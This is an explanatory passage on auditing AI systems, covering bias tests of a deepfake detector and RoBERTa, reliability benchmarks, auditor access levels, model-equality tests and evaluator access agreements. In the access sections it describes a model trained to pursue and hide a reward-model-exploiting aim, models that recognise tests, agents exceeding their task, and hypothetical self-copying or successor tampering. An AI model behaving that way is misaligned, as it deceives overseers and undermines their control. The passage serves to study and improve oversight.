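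Earlier that year, IQT Labs and BNH.AI had analysed 169 AI failures that made the news between 1988 and 2021, and classed 95% of them as unintentional. People had repeatedly overestimated a tool or misunderstood its limits. The true share of unintentional failures may be lower, because victims of attacks often keep quiet, but the auditors had good reason to look for more than hostile attacks. They took their questions from an ethics framework for the US intelligence community, which was too long to answer in full in three months, so they chose four perspectives.

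| Perspective | What the auditors examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| User experience | How the tool presents its results | Users couldn't tell that the training data contained only one kind of fake |
| Bias | The detectors and their training data | One detector wrongly flagged East Asian faces over six times as often as White ones |
| Ethics | How an analyst might use the results, and whom this could affect | Unclear criteria for "fake", and possible unequal treatment of people in the videos |
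| Security | The software and infrastructure | Serious vulnerabilities, in keeping with an unfinished prototype |

The auditors made the first of these findings by studying the training data. Five of the six detectors were the top performers in a contest Facebook launched in December 2019, and their developers had trained them on videos Facebook supplied. Brennen and Ashley came to believe that every training video labelled "fake" was a face swap, in which software puts one person's face onto another's body. Facebook had not told the contestants this, and users could not learn it from FakeFinder's documentation or interface. An analyst might therefore take a clean result as evidence that a video was genuine when someone had altered it in a different way.

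It is less clear how badly FakeFinder did on other fakes. In 2021 Brennen and Ashley wrote that they couldn't say which other kinds it would detect. Facebook had included some other kinds in the contest's test data, so the winning detectors may have caught a few. But by 2023 IQT Labs said that many models trained on these data failed to find other kinds of deepfake. Auditors could settle the question by running the tool on 100 videos of each kind and comparing the detection rates. The name "deepfake detector" was misleading in any case, and changing it would have taken little effort. IQT Labs thinks the limitation would have been no concern if the interface had called the tool a face-swap detector.

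Newer detectors have similar problems. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, reports that they often do worse in real use, partly because they don't suit the languages and settings in which people need them.

### The sixfold false-positive rate

The auditors suspected bias because Facebook's own researchers had reported in April 2021 that the contest winners did worse on people with darker skin. BNH.AI tested two of the six detectors, Selimsef and NTech. The videos had no record of race or sex, so the team labelled a small subset by eye, which IQT Labs acknowledges may have introduced its own bias. The team also had to decide whose race counts when a video shows one person's face on another's body. It found no precedent, so it tested Selimsef both ways and got similar results.

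*Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, by BNH.AI founders Hall and Burt (2022), reports that NTech wrongly flagged real videos of East Asian people 6.4 times as often as real videos of White people, although its overall accuracy was almost identical for the two groups. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have missed the gap.

However, the ratio probably rests on very few errors. Hall and Burt's slides give ratios instead of counts, but readers can work out the approximate rates. If w is the false-positive rate for White faces, the rate for East Asian faces is 6.438w. The slides also show that the detector correctly cleared real videos of East Asian people 0.973 times as often, so

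(1 − 6.438w) ÷ (1 − w) = 0.973

This makes w about 0.5% and the East Asian rate about 3.2%. The slides also imply that the detector raised no false alarms for Black people, South Asian people or men.

If the subset contained 400 real videos of White people and 100 of East Asian people, these rates would mean about two false alarms for the first group and three for the second. Even if a false alarm were equally likely for a video of either group, at least three out of five would involve East Asian people about 6% of the time. The result was therefore a good reason to run a larger test, and the auditors recommended testing the other four detectors. But the lab's 2023 summary repeats the sixfold figure without these caveats.

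### Asking outsiders what the team had missed

To assess the ethics, IQT Labs filled in an ethical matrix for a hypothetical intelligence analyst sorting through videos. Unlike the matrix for the benefits chatbot, it had fixed columns for autonomy, well-being and justice. The rows covered six groups, including the people who appear in the videos. The auditors interviewed FakeFinder's developers, completed the matrix and then showed it to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, none of whom was connected with the tool.

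After these conversations, the auditors drew up a second matrix focused on false alarms and missed fakes, with new rows for people who watch videos and people who make them. They also recommended that any organisation using FakeFinder recognise that some people make deepfakes for harmless reasons. This means that even a correct "fake" result is not evidence of wrongdoing. Accuracy tests could not have revealed this limitation, because it concerns what an analyst may conclude from a correct result.

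### RoBERTa and the names in 13 novels

RoBERTa is a language model that Facebook released in 2019 for developers to build into other products. Fischer reports in *Interrogating RoBERTa* that IQT Labs added two data scientists, a software engineer with quality assurance experience and a data visualisation expert to its team for the audit. RoBERTa had no interface and no stated user, so the auditors had no particular product to examine, and Brennen compared judging its ethics to judging the ethics of a hammer.

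The team therefore assumed that the user was an analyst who wanted a list of everyone named in a pile of documents. A model that found English names but missed Russian or Arabic ones would leave people off the list. To test for this, the data scientists randomly replaced the characters' names in 13 English-language novels with names from other languages. The heroine of *Anne of Green Gables*, for example, might become Ольга. They then measured recall, the share of the names that the model found, and divided the recall for each language by the recall for English.

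In IQT's *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, the auditors counted a difference as bias only if it broke the four-fifths rule, because they thought many studies mistook differences within the margin of error for bias. None of the widely spoken languages broke the rule, which frustrated the team, who had expected to find bias. They then tested rarer languages, and recall finally fell below the threshold for names in Saisiyat, a language spoken by a small community in northern Taiwan.

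As with the chatbot, a gap that matters could pass the four-fifths rule. A model that missed 23% of Russian names and only 5% of English ones would pass with a ratio of 0.81. The test also changed only the names, so it couldn't show how well the model would do on documents written entirely in Russian.

The auditors then tried to explain the drop. Facebook had trained this version of RoBERTa on text in about 100 languages, and Saisiyat was not one of them. Saisiyat names also contain unusual combinations of characters. The team guessed that the model was recognising familiar fragments within names instead of relying on grammar and context. If so, adding a common fragment to a name should make it easier to find. They added "son", as in Robertson, so that Sofía became Sofíason, and recall improved. Adding rare fragments lowered recall.

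This follow-up experiment also strengthens the original finding. Testing one language after another until something fails can produce a fluke, but a fluke would not have led the auditors to a correct prediction about names in other languages. The auditors also found two security vulnerabilities in software commonly used to run such models. Developers had patched both by the time IQT Labs (2022) announced the report.

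### What came from judgement and what came from testing

Most of the findings needed both, in different proportions.

| Finding | What human judgement contributed | What testing contributed |
|---|---|---|
| FakeFinder's training fakes were face swaps | Comparing the tool's stated purpose with its training data | Little: detection rates for other fakes remained uncertain |
| A "fake" result may be harmless | Outsiders' comments on the ethical matrix | Nothing |
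| One detector had unequal false alarms | Suspicion from earlier research, and the choice of groups and measures | The size of the gap |
| RoBERTa missed Saisiyat names | The decision to continue with rarer languages | The drop itself, and the absence of one in most other languages |
| RoBERTa relied on name fragments | A guess based on the spelling of Saisiyat names | Support for the guess |

Testing also showed that the auditors had been wrong to expect bias against names in common languages. IQT Labs warns that data scientists tend to think well of AI models and may agree too easily if they all have similar backgrounds. It recommends mixed teams that start by assuming the tool has faults. That assumption makes people search harder, but it can also make them too ready to believe what they find, as the later use of the sixfold figure suggests.

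### When to stop searching

RoBERTa's auditors tried more than a dozen languages before they discovered the problem with Saisiyat. The world has over 7,000 languages, too many for them to test. Brennen limited each audit to a few people, a few months and a few questions, because a company under pressure to release a product won't wait for an open-ended search. These limits are a practical reason to stop, but reaching them isn't evidence that the auditors have found everything.

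One alternative is to stop when the expected harm from an undiscovered problem falls below the cost of looking for it. Suppose the welfare office wants its chatbot to answer people in their own languages. The auditors think there is a 5% chance that the chatbot wrongly discourages an extra 10% of eligible people in any given language, at a cost of $1,800 each. For 1,200 people who write in Spanish, the expected harm is

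0.05 × 0.10 × 1,200 × $1,800 = $10,800 a year

For a language with ten users, it is $90. If a test costs $500, the auditors would test Spanish and skip the other language. This rule always excludes the smallest groups, whose members may find it hardest to get help elsewhere.

Random sampling would give small groups a better chance of being tested. If the auditors tested 60 languages drawn at random from all 7,000 and found no serious drop in performance, they could conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that no more than about 5% of languages, or 350, have one. IQT Labs began with widely spoken languages, so its early results could not support a similar conclusion about rare ones.

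An explanation can shorten the search much more. Once the team suspected that unusual name fragments were the cause, it could have ranked the untested languages by how unfamiliar their spelling was to the model and tested the least familiar first. If those had passed, the team would have had little reason to test the rest.

For the benefits chatbot, the auditors could combine these approaches in a rule they write before testing. They would test every language with at least 50 eligible users and 20 other languages chosen at random, then stop unless they had found a new kind of failure, in which case they would draw 20 more. The chatbot could send anyone who writes in an untested language to a caseworker. IQT Labs decided that complete assurance was unrealistic and that possible unidentified harm was not necessarily a reason to reject a tool, but this is sensible only if people know what the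 auditors tested and where they stopped.

Later auditors can also continue the search with less work if they can reuse the tests. IQT Labs' early audits each took several months and covered one system. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) turned the name-swapping test into software that can compare many models. The researchers keep the list of names secret so that developers have to fix the underlying problem instead of training their models on the test.

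### Humanity's First Exam

IQT Labs looked for conditions that made a model fail more often, while *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently models answer simple questions. It tested consistency because the best current models answer such questions so well that a single attempt at each may not reveal any failures. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every try across all the variants.

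Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four right answers in a row only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. This matters to a claimant who needs four correct facts from the chatbot in one conversation.

To describe a limitation, auditors also need to know whether the errors have something in common. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A welfare office could respond by not accepting photographs of claimants' payslips. If the errors were scattered across all kinds of question, the office could only publish the failure rate and have someone check important answers.

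The researchers kept only questions that had caused at least one of five earlier models to fail, so the 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use, and the exam may miss weaknesses that are new to later models. To keep the exam current, they are inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

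Google reports significant progress on the exam over six months. But Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while their accuracy rose steadily. The two results are compatible because the exam consists of single questions, while agents have to complete many steps. Princeton also found no consistent improvement in agents' ability to tell which tasks they will fail, so users can't count on an agent to warn them.

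### Limits that appear only in combination

Kelly and colleagues excluded tools so that their results would reflect the model alone. An auditor of a finished product has to test the model with its tools. Suppose the benefits chatbot correctly reads a claimant's income as $1,150 a month and passes the number to a calculator that takes weekly figures. The calculator correctly converts $1,150 a week to about $4,980 a month, and the chatbot tells her she earns far too much to qualify. An auditor who tested the chatbot and the calculator separately would find nothing wrong.

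*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports a test of 12 models in five harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The 100 tasks include reconciling receipts and preparing replies to long email threads, typically in a workspace of nearly 200 files, some of them outdated or misleading. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 62.5% of attempts. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times.

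GPT-6 Astra's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. It failed about a quarter of the tasks in all three attempts and completed about half in all three. If every task had been equally hard, those shares would have been about 5% and 24%. An auditor looking for limitations should start by reading the transcripts of the tasks it failed every time. The remaining quarter had mixed results, although some of that inconsistency may come from the judge, which scored each attempt only once.

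The harness made little difference on average. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports average success rates of 42.9% to 45.2% across the five harnesses. But some models' scores varied widely. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. A buyer who knew only the model's best score could greatly overestimate how well it would perform in a different harness.

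Running two models in sequence can also expose a limitation that neither shows alone. IQT Labs had a version of RoBERTa complete sentences of the form "Nina is carefully holding a ...", using names from many languages, and passed the results to another model that rated how positive they sounded. Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic names led to negative ratings. IQT asks what might happen if an employer used such a model to judge job applicants. The experiment doesn't show which model was responsible, because the second one also saw the names. The auditors could have found out by removing the names before the second step.

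Finding the cause from outside a finished product is even harder. Facebook's automated moderation once flagged the name of Plymouth Hoe, a British landmark, as offensive. Chadda and colleagues suspect that either a component for recognising names failed to identify the landmark or a keyword filter overrode that component, but they can't tell which without knowing how Facebook built the system.

Other limitations depend on how people use the output. In one ShellBench task, agents had to recommend a restaurant for a group dinner. They chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed solely because the answer didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. The omission wouldn't affect someone who only wanted to book a table, but anyone who had to justify the choice would have to search the files again.

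The benefits chatbot could have the same limitation if it sends caseworkers a note saying only "income over limit". A caseworker would spot the mistake if she saw that the chatbot had counted $200 of child maintenance as income, but the note doesn't show the figures. The auditors could give caseworkers 50 notes that contain known errors, 25 with the figures and 25 without, and count how many errors they catch in each set.

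## What access auditors get and what it lets them find

Testing a finished chatbot from the outside can show that it misleads some claimants, but often not which part of the system is responsible. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises a paper of the same name by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argue that auditors also need to look inside the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box auditors send messages and read the answers. Grey-box auditors also see a few internal quantities, such as the model's scores for each possible next word. White-box auditors can examine the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the training data and the development documents. Casper and colleagues classify access to data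 and documents separately, as "outside-the-box" access, because people can study them without examining the network.

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which change to a message would push the model furthest towards a failure, so she may find rare failures much sooner than a black-box auditor, who has to try one message after another. She can also train the model further to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. She still needs black-box tests, because the model affects claimants through its outputs.

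### Eight kinds of access

Anyone can use a public product, so the developer can't choose the auditor or edit the findings. The European Broadcasting Union's journalists found significant issues in many news answers using only public access. They couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the model or its search tool had caused a particular error.

A programming interface (API) lets an auditor send a model thousands of messages from her own software, with settings she controls. She could use one to measure how much more often the model misreads English written by second-language speakers than by native speakers. But a supplier's API usually gives access to the model without the instructions, search tool and filters that, for example, a welfare office has added to its chatbot, so she couldn't assume that the chatbot has the same failure rate.

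Written reasoning can show what a model took into account. METR learned from it that the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were exceeding their task. But Anthropic learned from the Claude incidents that innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove a model did nothing wrong.

Developers can also provide a version without safeguards, which has no filters and doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Auditors can use it to find out whether the model can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. They can't infer from this how dangerous the public product is, because most people who ask that product for such help will get a refusal. Auditors who can train the model themselves may be able to remove the refusals. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that ARC, which METR grew out of, could not train the early version of GPT-4 it tested. ARC said it would need to do its own training,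 and test the final version, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risks at launch.

With access to the internals, auditors can intervene in the model's calculations. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported finding internal patterns linked to recognising a test. When its researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with models that recognise tests. But with current tools, researchers can understand only part of a network's calculations, so failing to find a hidden goal doesn't show that the model has none.

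Auditors with access to training data can find gaps between what a product's developers claim it does and what it could have learned from that data. For example, IQT Labs concluded that the fakes in FakeFinder's training data were all face swaps. Auditors can't tell from the data alone how the model behaves, because it may have learned less than the data contain or generalised beyond them.

Usage logs show how often something happens in practice. OpenAI's logs showed that "calculator hacking" was far more common than its simulation had predicted. Logs usually end when the conversation does, so the welfare office's logs would record that the chatbot had discouraged a claimant, but not whether she applied anyway.

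Auditors can use documents and staff's answers to understand decisions that leave no trace in a model's behaviour. METR used internal materials, written answers and interviews for its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report. For a later review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

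In a longer investigation in 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining staff polls, interviews and data on unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on this private evidence. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a view outsiders couldn't have reached from the public report alone.

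Staff testimony also has limits. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, which is a reason to measure productivity but can't replace measuring it.

### The hidden-objectives experiment

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, offers some evidence of how much auditors' access matters. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a secret aim, then asked four teams to find it.

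The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and added documents describing them to the training data. They then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes and to conceal this. It also exploited others that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models instead of separate habits.

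Four teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden aim. They did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data. They studied the model's internal features, tried to provoke revealing answers and searched the data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team had only an API and did not find it.

This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but the sample is tiny. If one team was going to fail whatever its access, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the one with the API. The teams also differed in people and methods. In addition, the training data contained documents describing the mistakes the model exploited. If a real developer's model acquired an aim by accident, its training data would probably not contain documents that revealed it so directly.

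The successful teams had several advantages at once, so their success doesn't show which one mattered most. In a follow-up, the researchers, who by then knew the model's objective, found that they could get the model to reveal it by having it write the user's next message instead of its own. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require an interface that allows it, and many commercial ones don't. Auditors negotiating with a developer should therefore ask about such details of the API before giving up on black-box methods. The experiment shows that people with deep access and a few days can uncover a planted objective, but it is unknown how often they would uncover an unplanned one.

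### Is the audited model the one people use?

All of these findings depend on the auditors having examined the model that people actually use. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, but the version on the site was experimental and differed from the one Meta had released. A provider can also change a product after the audit without telling anyone. It might store the network's numbers less precisely to save money, rewrite the model's instructions or send some messages to a cheaper model.

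Auditors can detect many such changes from the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditors send a fixed set of messages several times during the audit and keep the answers. Later they send the same messages to the public product. A formula called a kernel scores how similar any two answers to the same message are, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The difference between the samples is

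average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Suppose the three averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55. The result is then 0.62 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.12. To judge whether this is more than chance, the auditors shuffle the old and new answers to each message many times and recalculate the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, they conclude that something has changed.

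Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time when it had about ten answers per message. In the summer of 2024, they used it on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. A difference isn't necessarily a deterioration, so the auditors would still need to repeat their scored tests. The text comparison itself needs no scoring, and the auditors can run it every week, but as with any repeated test, they have to allow for false alarms.

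The test is much weaker against a provider that replaces the model only some of the time. If 10% of answers come from another model, the difference the test measures falls to about a hundredth of its full size, and the auditors need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on outputs have difficulty detecting such mixtures and slightly less precise copies of the same model. A provider might also recognise the auditors' account and give it the approved version, which is harder to do if the auditors send their messages from ordinary accounts.

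Auditors with deeper access can make a stronger check by calculating a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. Special hardware can then certify that the product is running weights with the same hash. For the benefits chatbot, the certificate would also have to cover the chatbot's instructions, its filters and the regulations in its search tool, or the office could change the chatbot's advice without changing the model. Some changes call for a new audit even if the provider announces them. UK AISI recommends testing again after significant changes such as a model update, a new tool or a new way for customers to train the model.

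### Why the finished model may be too late

Outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks could arise while the company is still using the model internally. Months before release, a misaligned model might copy itself onto company computers without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Late tests also miss faults in a company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

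Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, so a test scheduled for just before release would never have taken place.

However, results from early testing don't automatically apply to the finished model, because further training may remove a fault found in an intermediate checkpoint or introduce a new one. Testing every checkpoint would also be expensive. As a compromise, UK AISI suggests testing during training once a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks. A welfare office would still need a test of the finished system, because that is what claimants use. Early access matters more for risks inside the developer's organisation.

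### What developers risk by opening up

Deeper access gives outsiders more opportunity to leak or steal things. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, with support from Google, and list seven security risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities from its outputs;
- manipulation of the model;
- ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
- stolen passwords or keys;
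- access that continues after the evaluation ends.

Evaluators are small organisations, which makes them attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

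Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer who sees the questions could train the model on them, so any arrangement has to protect both sides' confidential information. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to do this when remote evaluators have access to more than the model's inputs and outputs.

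Most of these risks are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. Auditors can work on the developer's premises and equipment, so that no weights leave the building. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors can run white-box methods without being able to copy the network. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI model summarise it. Apollo Research argues that outsiders can also increase trust without publishing secrets, by reviewing sensitive training records and reporting only their conclusion. Readers then have to take the auditors' word for it, so the auditors should at least say what kind of evidence they saw.

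### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of an advanced AI developer can justify. Readers can use these levels to tell a deep audit from a superficial one.

| Level | What the audit covers and what auditors must take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system; auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all advanced developers |
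| AAL-2 | Risks across the company; auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, procedures and risks; auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range; auditors can also rule out any deception by the company that would matter | Not yet feasible |

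If a company supplies its usage logs, auditors at the lowest assurance level might accept them as complete. At the next level, they might trace a random sample of known conversations to see how many are missing from the logs, as METR did with the agents' message board. At AAL-4, they would have to be sure that the company wasn't keeping a second set of logs. METR's tracing could not have ruled that out, because it left some of the board's activity unaccounted for.

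The scale combines breadth and depth in a single number, so it can't show when an audit has gone very deep into one question and ignored the rest of the company. Auditors should therefore state the scope alongside the level.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

After the summer's incidents, six companies signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive "employee-like" access. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

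NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under this tier. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, offers similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

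OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with separate terms for each assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest descriptions of these terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
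|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Models and data | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Relevant code and data, training runs with available reasoning and rewards, intermediate checkpoints | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
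| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Only those OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest others | Only those OpenAI authorises |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Two reports; redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | One report; redactions, and no results about models used only internally |

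Even METR's access has limits. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, while UA.News says Anthropic can redact all three. If METR can't see the architecture at all, it has to rely on Anthropic for any claim that depends on the architecture.

OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, are harder to compare. Mowshowitz reports that METR will be able to sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement for a second test of OpenAI's monitors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the sampling arrangement is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its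 work is closer to technical help than to an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some.

Some of the restrictions could keep a finding from the public. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. If it finds deception in the internal model, the unredacted report will go only to the board committee that oversees safety. This is a serious gap because internal use is one of the main reasons for bringing evaluators into the company.

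Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are out of scope, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where such an incident might appear. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

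OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, researchers at Nightingale think these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. But OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can publicly explain the conditions it worked under. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the reports are specific enough, readers will be able to tell whether the auditors found no problems or lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion.

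METR's access at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 on the assurance scale, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's agreements give deep access to particular subjects but leave out much of the company. Neither company's terms would let an evaluator rule out deliberate deception.

### Clearing information for publication

Evaluators who have seen confidential material have to agree with the company on what they can publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a procedure for doing this with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the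 companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The procedure prevented a company from vetoing the overall conclusions, but it had two weak points. A company could leave without public notice at any time before it cleared its information, so readers would not have known if one had withdrawn to avoid embarrassment. METR also mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions.

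Another way to limit redactions is to have an outsider judge them. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, in principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but the agreement should set a deadline, or a company could delay a report by making the repair slowly.

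Even with good terms, redactions can leave readers with little to check. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR responded by listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

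Cotra (2026) had argued the opposite in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too new to have settled methods that auditors could check claims against, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is secret. Her argument is especially strong for METR's assessment, because METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. McCandlish's concern is reasonable for technical details that competitors could copy. Where a conclusion depends on interpreting such details, Anthropic could show the same evidence to a second team and let it publish whether it agrees with METR.

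## Writing the report and putting the findings to use

Once the auditors know what they may publish, they have to write it so that other people can act on it. If they write only that "the chatbot failed on 7.5% of second-language messages", the welfare office won't know what to fix and claimants won't know what to watch for. To turn this result into a finding, the auditors add the conditions under which the failure occurs, the evidence, the uncertainty, the harm and who suffers it, a remedy, and what they did not test.

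### A finding for the benefits chatbot

| Part | The chatbot tells some eligible people that they don't qualify |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Release of 1 October; adults asking in English on their own behalf, with no caseworker present. One cause is that the chatbot counts child maintenance as income when a claimant calls it a "pension" |
| Evidence | 400 approved applications, each described once by a fluent writer and once by a second-language writer. Two caseworkers scored every answer, and a third settled disagreements |
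| Rate | Second-language: 30 of 400 (7.5%, 95% interval 4% to 13%). Fluent: 12 of 400 (3%). Gap: 4.5 points (0.3 to 8.7). The intervals allow for the fact that only 20 people wrote the second-language messages |
| Severity | High: each person loses about $1,800 and will probably never learn of the mistake |
| People affected | Each year, about 150 of 2,000 eligible second-language claimants and 240 of 8,000 fluent ones |
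| Remedy | Have the chatbot ask what an ambiguous word means before it adds up income. Until a retest, have a caseworker check every answer that tells someone she doesn't qualify |
| Not tested | Messages that leave out facts, people asking for a relative, languages other than English, and the income thresholds that apply from January |

The fifth row could change what the office does. Second-language writers run the higher risk, but fluent writers outnumber them four to one and make up most of the people who lose money. If the office had read only about the gap in risk, it might have added a Spanish version and left most of the harm in place. The auditors should state that the figures in this row assume the chatbot fails as often on real messages as on the test messages.

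The results in the third row exceed both of the auditors' thresholds, a 5% failure rate and a gap of 2 points, but both intervals extend below them. The auditors therefore can't claim to have shown that the true figures are over the thresholds. They can still recommend the repair, because a clarifying question takes little time and a wrong "no" deprives a family of six months of benefit.

The last row is the easiest to leave out. FakeFinder's users, for example, couldn't find out that it was trained on only one kind of fake. Without that row, someone asking on behalf of her father might assume the failure rate applied to her.

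### What a report has to contain

California now sets some of these requirements by law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), enacted in September, says that a registered auditor's report on a covered audit must include:

- the scope and objectives;
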